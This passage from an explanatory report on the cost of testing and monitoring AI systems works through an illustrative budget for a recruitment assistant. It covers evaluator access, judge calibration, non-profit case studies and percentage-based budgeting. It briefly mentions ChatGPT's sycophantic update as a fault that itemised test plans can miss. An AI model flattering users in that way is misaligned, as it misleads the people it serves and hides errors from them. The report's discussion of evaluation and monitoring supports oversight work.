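The two reports cover different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern makes sense because evaluators who see more confidential information also have more that they can't publish. Readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgement, which is harder when the evidence is ambiguous. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both uncertain about what it meant.

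Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the general problem of turning access into useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second team can repeat a test to check its result, but would find it much harder to check an impression from six weeks of meetings.

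Evaluators have proposed some partial remedies. METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Where it could, it also listed the important evidence it was unable to discuss. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing specific safety claims, so that readers know exactly what the evaluators tried to disprove. AVERI's Carly Tryens favours secure technical enclaves, in which auditors can analyse sensitive data without the company having to hand it over, as MINT Research describes.

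Security adds to the cost of these tests. METR reported two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But every organisation with access to unreleased models is another target and has to pay for protection that an ordinary tester does not need.

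Even clear evidence has little effect if nobody has to act on it. Alfour makes this objection to evaluation in general, and Apollo partly agrees, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect development decisions. The voluntary agreements give evaluators a right to publish but no power to stop a release. M-25-21 sets a firmer rule for federal agencies, which must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

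## How organisations budget for testing over a system's lifetime

The supermarket chain knows the price of one test and roughly how often to repeat it. Its budget for the recruitment assistant's lifetime also has to cover work that no provider bills for, such as correcting the answer key after a pay rise. The spending falls into eight categories.

| Budget line | What it pays for | How the cost behaves | Who usually bears it |
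|---|---|---|---|
| Building the suite | Questions, answers, scoring software, a checked model judge | Fixed, paid once | Developer and deployer, each for its own suite |
| Upkeep | New questions and corrected answers | Fixed, every year | Developer and deployer, each for its own suite |
| Scheduled tests | Weekly or quarterly runs | Fixed once the schedule is set | Developer and deployer, each for its own suite |
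| Tests after changes | Regression tests and limited releases | Triggered by each change | Deployer, even if the developer made the change |
| Traffic scoring | Verdicts on real conversations | Can rise with use | Deployer |
| Staff | People who run tests and read the failures | Fixed, rising in steps | Developer and deployer |
| Audits | Independent checks | Fixed if a law sets the date, otherwise triggered | Whoever the law or contract names |
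| Incident reserve | Tracing a fault, repairing it, contacting applicants | Triggered by faults | Deployer first, though a contract may shift some of it |

A developer can spread its testing costs over all its customers. If it spent $10 million a year on testing and had 100,000 business customers, that would be $100 each, which it could recover through token prices. The chain has to cover the whole cost of testing its assistant because nobody else uses it. It also has to pay to test a replacement whenever the developer withdraws a model.

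The cost of scoring traffic rises with use only if the chain scores a fixed share of conversations. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the amount of traffic, so 200 conversations a week give about the same margin of error whether applicants send 10,000 messages or 100,000. The chain might still score every message to catch individual bad answers. At 2.75 cents per verdict, a year's 520,000 messages would cost $14,300.

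Some organisations pay much more for judging. OODA Loop's *AI agent evaluations*, which draws on an interview with a co-founder of the monitoring company Monte Carlo, warns that a model judge can cost more than the agent it scores. Monte Carlo sells tools for this kind of work, but the claim is plausible. The assistant's answers cost 15 cents each, so six separate checks on every answer would cost more than the answers.

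Engineers can reduce the judging bill, but the work is worthwhile only at a large scale. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* describes a service that makes hundreds of thousands of judge calls a day. Microsoft restructured the judges' instructions, which raised the cached share of their input from under 1% to roughly 70% in its tests of agents. With the same share and a 90% discount on cached text, the chain would save about a third of its judging bill. That is nearly $5,000 a year if it scores every message, but only $95, about the cost of an hour of an engineer's time, if it scores a sample of 10,000.

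### One year of testing

The illustrative yearly budget below uses October 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5 and the same token counts as the chain's 500-question test.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly automated tests | 52 × $266.25 | $13,845 |
| Monthly human reviews | 12 × 150 answers × $5 | $9,000 |
| Judging sampled conversations | 10,000 × $0.0275 | $275 |
| Half a post | 0.5 × $200,000 | $100,000 |
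| Total before audits | | $123,120 |

The half-time engineer who keeps the questions up to date, tests changes and reads the failed answers accounts for 81% of the total. The $200,000 is an assumed full cost for a full-time post, including benefits and office space. If someone at $50 an hour could do the job, half a post would cost $52,000 and the total would fall to $75,120. Halving token prices would save only $7,060.

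Model charges become the main cost only if the chain tests much more often. Running all 500 questions every day, with eight repeats, would cost $259,150 a year in model use alone (365 × 4,000 × $0.1775). The assistant would answer 1.46 million test questions a year, nearly three times the number of messages it gets from applicants.

The chain could get much of the benefit of a daily full run with eight repeats for about 2% of the cost. It could ask 50 questions once a day to notice sudden failures, and do the full run with eight repeats once a quarter to measure reliability. The daily questions would cost $3,239 a year and the quarterly runs $2,840.

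### Three years and a change of model

Before release, the chain has to build its test suite. Suppose an engineer spends three months building the software and the robustness, fairness and stress tests, at a cost of $50,000. Recruiters write and check the 500 questions for $5,000. The chain also compares its model judge's assessments with those of recruiters on 100 answers, for $500.

The 100 answers are the minimum recommended by Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*. They also want a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6 between the judge and human experts. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the judge agrees with recruiters on 88 of the 100 answers, the same rate as in the earlier example. It passes 86 of them and the recruiters pass 78, so they would agree on about 70% by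 chance:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.60

The unrounded result is 0.598, just below the threshold. A shortfall this small in a sample of 100 is not enough reason to reject a judge, but it shows that a judge with a high agreement rate may need more work. Each attempt to improve the judge would need another $500 of human verdicts on fresh answers.

In the second year, the developer withdraws the model. The chain compares eight possible replacements by dropping the weakest in rounds, which takes 1,200 runs and costs $213. Full tests of the old and new models cost $533, and having recruiters read 150 answers from each costs another $1,500. An engineer then spends six weeks adjusting the instructions and repeating the fairness and stress tests, which costs $25,000. The whole change costs $27,246.

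| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial build | $55,500 | | | $55,500 |
| Routine testing and staff | $123,120 | $123,120 | $123,120 | $369,360 |
| Model use for 12 tests after changes a year | $3,195 | $3,195 | $3,195 | $9,585 |
| Forced change of model | | $27,246 | | $27,246 |
| Total before audits and incidents | $181,815 | $153,561 | $126,315 | $461,691 |

Engineers' time makes up 81% of the three-year total, model charges 11%, and recruiters' time the remaining 7%.

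A new model may recover some of the cost of the change. If it cost a fifth less, as Claude Opus 5.5 does compared with Opus 5, and used as many tokens, the chain would save $2,769 a year on the weekly tests and $15,600 a year on answering applicants. The change would pay for itself in about 18 months, but mostly through savings outside the testing budget, so a finance department that looked only at that budget would see a loss.

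One forced change in three years may be optimistic, since Facchini lost access to three of four models within a year. With one change every year, the chain's three-year total would rise to about $516,000.

The chain also has to budget for audits and incidents. An independent check like the one described in the previous section would add $3,600 a year. The reserve for incidents is harder to set because the number of faults varies. Suppose the chain expects four faults a year on average, each costing $10,000 to trace and repair. A reserve of $40,000 covers the average, but if faults arise independently, it will be too small in 37% of years. A reserve of $70,000 would be enough in about 95% of years. The chain can carry over unspent money if its accounting rules allow it.

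### What organisations have disclosed

Organisations seldom publish what they spend on testing a product. Some of the few available figures come from non-profits working in low- and middle-income countries. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, with the Agency Fund and IDinsight, advises such organisations on how to test AI systems and how to assess whether people use them and whether the systems change behaviour and improve lives. In December 2026, the Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* (2026) introduced case studies of organisations that test their own products. A Taiwanese news report on the case studies, 林's *導入生成式AI別只看算力成本 評估模型耗費人力才是預算大頭* (2026), gives costs for two of them.

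| Organisation | Technical cost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Girl Effect, which runs health chatbots for girls and young women | $80 for model use in an A/B test | 28 person-months to build and run the evaluation |
| Audere, a health non-profit | $500 per quarterly evaluation | More than 12 person-months to build the framework |

Even at $2,000 per person-month, a deliberately low figure, Girl Effect's staff time would have cost $56,000, or 700 times the cost of its model use. At the same rate, Audere's work would have cost at least $24,000, enough to pay the technical costs of its quarterly evaluations for 12 years.

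Girl Effect's own figures make the $80 easier to believe. Its *Building with GenAI* (2025) reports that over 23,000 people in South Africa asked the organisation's chatbot more than 65,000 questions, at $0.00683 per interaction. If each question was one interaction, answering them all cost about $444. Girl Effect also built a benchmark and checks for toxic replies, invented facts, off-topic questions and sensitive disclosures from girls. This kind of work takes a lot of staff time, even if the model is cheap to run.

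林 does not break down the 28 person-months, so they may include work that another organisation would count as product development. The report also says that a redesign raised women's share among users of FarmerChat, an advice service for farmers, from 33% to 65%. But the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which the head of FarmerChat's developer co-wrote, puts the current share at 35%. The two figures may measure different things, but the difference is a reason to treat the report's cost figures as approximate.

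Judging by these cases, the chain's estimate for its initial build seems too low. The chain allowed three months of an engineer's time, while Audere took more than 12 person-months. A year's work at the chain's rate would cost $200,000 instead of $50,000 and raise the three-year total by about a third, to roughly $612,000. Health advice probably needs more careful checking than questions about shifts, but the recruitment assistant also scores people for jobs, and tests of that scoring are hard to build.

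An organisation can start with less. The Center for Global Development recommends a minimum of 30 to 50 test items, two or three measures of success including at least one for safety, a pass mark for each measure, and a process for experts to review the answers. At the chain's prices, 50 questions would cost $500 to write and about $27 to run three times. Like the short daily check, this suite could reveal serious problems but not small declines. Under the playbook, engineers lead the work with help from subject experts, product owners and user researchers. In a small organisation, one person may fill several roles.

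Maintaining a test suite can gradually raise every other cost in the testing budget. Fine-tuning FarmerChat, which serves around 1.6 million farmers in six countries, raised its average recall on one crop benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5. Progress varied by crop, however, and the benchmark has to keep expanding to cover more crops, places and languages. If the recruitment chain added 100 questions a year and never retired any, its suite would grow from 500 to 700 questions in two years. Writing the new questions would cost $1,000 a year, and each run would then cost $373 instead of $266.

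For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed people who build and deploy AI in health, justice and public services. Teams called expert review slow, costly and difficult to scale, but unavoidable when mistakes could do serious harm. At Intelehealth, a telemedicine non-profit, doctors used to review most of the AI's diagnoses and treatment recommendations. The organisation is now starting to use model judges trained on those reviews. It had already paid for the reviews it needed to train the judges, so a new organisation can't start with the cheaper method.

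Fuletra and You also found that teams began with the question that mattered most, rather than testing everything in a fixed order. RightWalk Foundation, which was building an agent to help people use a government apprenticeship website, first checked whether people would engage with it and left the choice of the cheapest model for later. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, because a team that finds no users can stop before it pays for a large test suite. For the chain, unfair scores are a greater risk than a lack of users, so it should pay for the fairness tests first.

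### Tests that teams cannot afford or cannot use

Many product teams have no separate budget for testing. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Their organisations ranged from start-ups to very large companies. Most used models made by other companies, as the chain does, and worked with limited resources and tight deadlines. Their testing ranged from "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right, to more formal tests.

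Some teams collected results but could not use them, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the retrieved documents or the model. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap". An organisation that budgets only for measurement will have the same problem. If the chain changes its assistant's instructions, policy documents and model in the same month and the score falls, testing every combination of the old and new versions takes eight runs of the suite. That would cost $2,130 and is possible only if the old model is still available. Testing each change as it happens takes three runs and costs $799. FarmerChat's developer tries to test one change at a time.

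The 19 interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences. They cite a larger study at Microsoft, in which Nahar and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and teams spent 76.6% of their effort, presumably their testing effort, on manual testing. These figures don't show how many companies test products already in use, because all the respondents worked for one company and an "evaluation mechanism" may operate only before release. But Microsoft has more money and expertise than most deployers, so it would be surprising if small companies did much better.

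Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops said some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. Rao and colleagues record complaints about the expense of long agent tasks, human reviewers and qualified staff. One participant said suppliers had no incentive to build monitoring until customers supported it, because customers would not otherwise pay for the extra feature. Administrative delay was another deterrent. A participant described waiting months for approval of studies involving people, even when they were exempt from full ethical review.

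These remarks do not show how many organisations have gone without monitoring, or how much cheaper it would have to be for them to adopt it. Rao and colleagues give no prices. The incentive problem is plausible, though, because a customer comparing two assistants can see their prices and features but not the faults that better monitoring would have caught.

Some monitoring costs also appear in other budgets. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning slightly weaker models or more expensive operation, so that people can still follow what agents are doing. If this raised the price of running the assistant by 5%, the chain would pay another $3,900 a year without any increase in its testing budget.

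### Budgeting by percentage

The easiest method is to set aside a fixed percentage of some other cost. One rule of thumb puts testing at 10% to 15% of spending on models, and another puts it at 15% to 25% of yearly development cost. Neither seems to be based on a published survey or study, so organisations cannot check which kinds of system the figures fit or whether they include staff. The European study's 17% estimate for AI Act compliance falls within the second range but gives it little support, because accuracy and robustness accounted for only about 6 of those 17 percentage points.

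The two rules can also give very different budgets for the same system. The chain spends $78,000 a year on model charges to answer applicants. Suppose it also pays two engineers $400,000 a year to develop the assistant.

| Method | Yearly testing budget |
|---|---|
| 10–15% of model spending | $7,800–$11,700 |
| 15–25% of development cost | $60,000–$100,000 |
| Adding up the items | $123,120 |

The first rule would not even pay for the weekly automated tests.

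A percentage of model spending is a particularly poor guide because cheap models can do just as much harm as expensive ones. If the chain switched to GPT-5.6 Luna and used the same number of tokens, its yearly model charges would fall from $78,000 to about $3,300. Under the rule, the chain could then spend at most $500 on testing, enough for a recruiter to read 100 answers, even though switching models would be a reason to test more.

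Budgeting by percentage still has practical advantages. A company can apply a percentage before it has designed any tests, and managers may find it harder to cut an agreed share than a list of separate items. A percentage also helps a large company spot a team that spends almost nothing on testing. A company would do better to calculate the percentage from its own past projects than to adopt either rule of thumb.

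### Budgeting by item

To add up the items, as in the three-year example, an organisation has to specify what it will test and who will do the work. It can then replace each guess with an actual cost. After three months, the chain could check whether half a post is enough and whether reading failed answers takes longer than expected.

Such a budget can look more accurate than it is. The chain can calculate its weekly token bill to the cent, but that bill is about a tenth of the budget, and the much larger staff cost is an estimate. An itemised budget also leaves out anything nobody thought of. The team that released ChatGPT's sycophantic update, for example, could have priced every test in its plan accurately and still not have budgeted for a sycophancy test.

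Listing the costs of a testing plan doesn't show whether the plan is worth paying for. A manager could correctly add up the price of daily tests with eight repeats, and the plan could still be wasteful.

### Budgeting by the losses that testing avoids

The third method compares the cost of testing with the harm it prevents. If a test shortens the life of faults, a simple estimate is

loss avoided = faults per year × days saved per fault × cost per day

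If the chain has four faults a year and each costs it $1,000 a day, its $123,120 budget breaks even when testing shortens each fault by about 31 days. If applicants' complaints would reveal most faults within a month anyway, the budget does not pay for itself on this measure. If the chain also counts the $3,000 a day that each fault costs wrongly rejected applicants, the break-even point falls to about eight days.

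A related method is to consider whether a test could change a decision. The Center for Global Development's *The Way Forward* recommends this "value-of-information" approach for choosing which development programmes to evaluate. Suppose a $1,016 test has a 5% chance of stopping a release that would cost the chain $10,000. The test saves $500 on average, so it is not worth running for that purpose alone. If the release would cost $100,000, the same test saves $5,000 on average and is well worth running.

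Both calculations are weak because they rely on a guess about losses. If each fault lost the chain $250 a day instead of $1,000, testing would have to shorten each fault by 123 days to break even. A manager can therefore get a larger or smaller budget by choosing a different figure. Averages also give too little weight to a rare fault that could ruin the company, and audits required by law belong in the budget even if they prevent no losses.

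The calculation is more dependable for comparing two plans than for setting the whole budget. If every test finds every fault, moving from weekly to daily tests would end each fault three days sooner on average and save the chain $12,000 a year. But testing daily with eight repeats would add $245,305 in model charges, which would be justified only if faults cost over $20,000 a day, about 20 times the chain's estimate. The short daily check of 50 questions costs $3,239 a year, so it would pay for itself if it found one sudden fault four days sooner.
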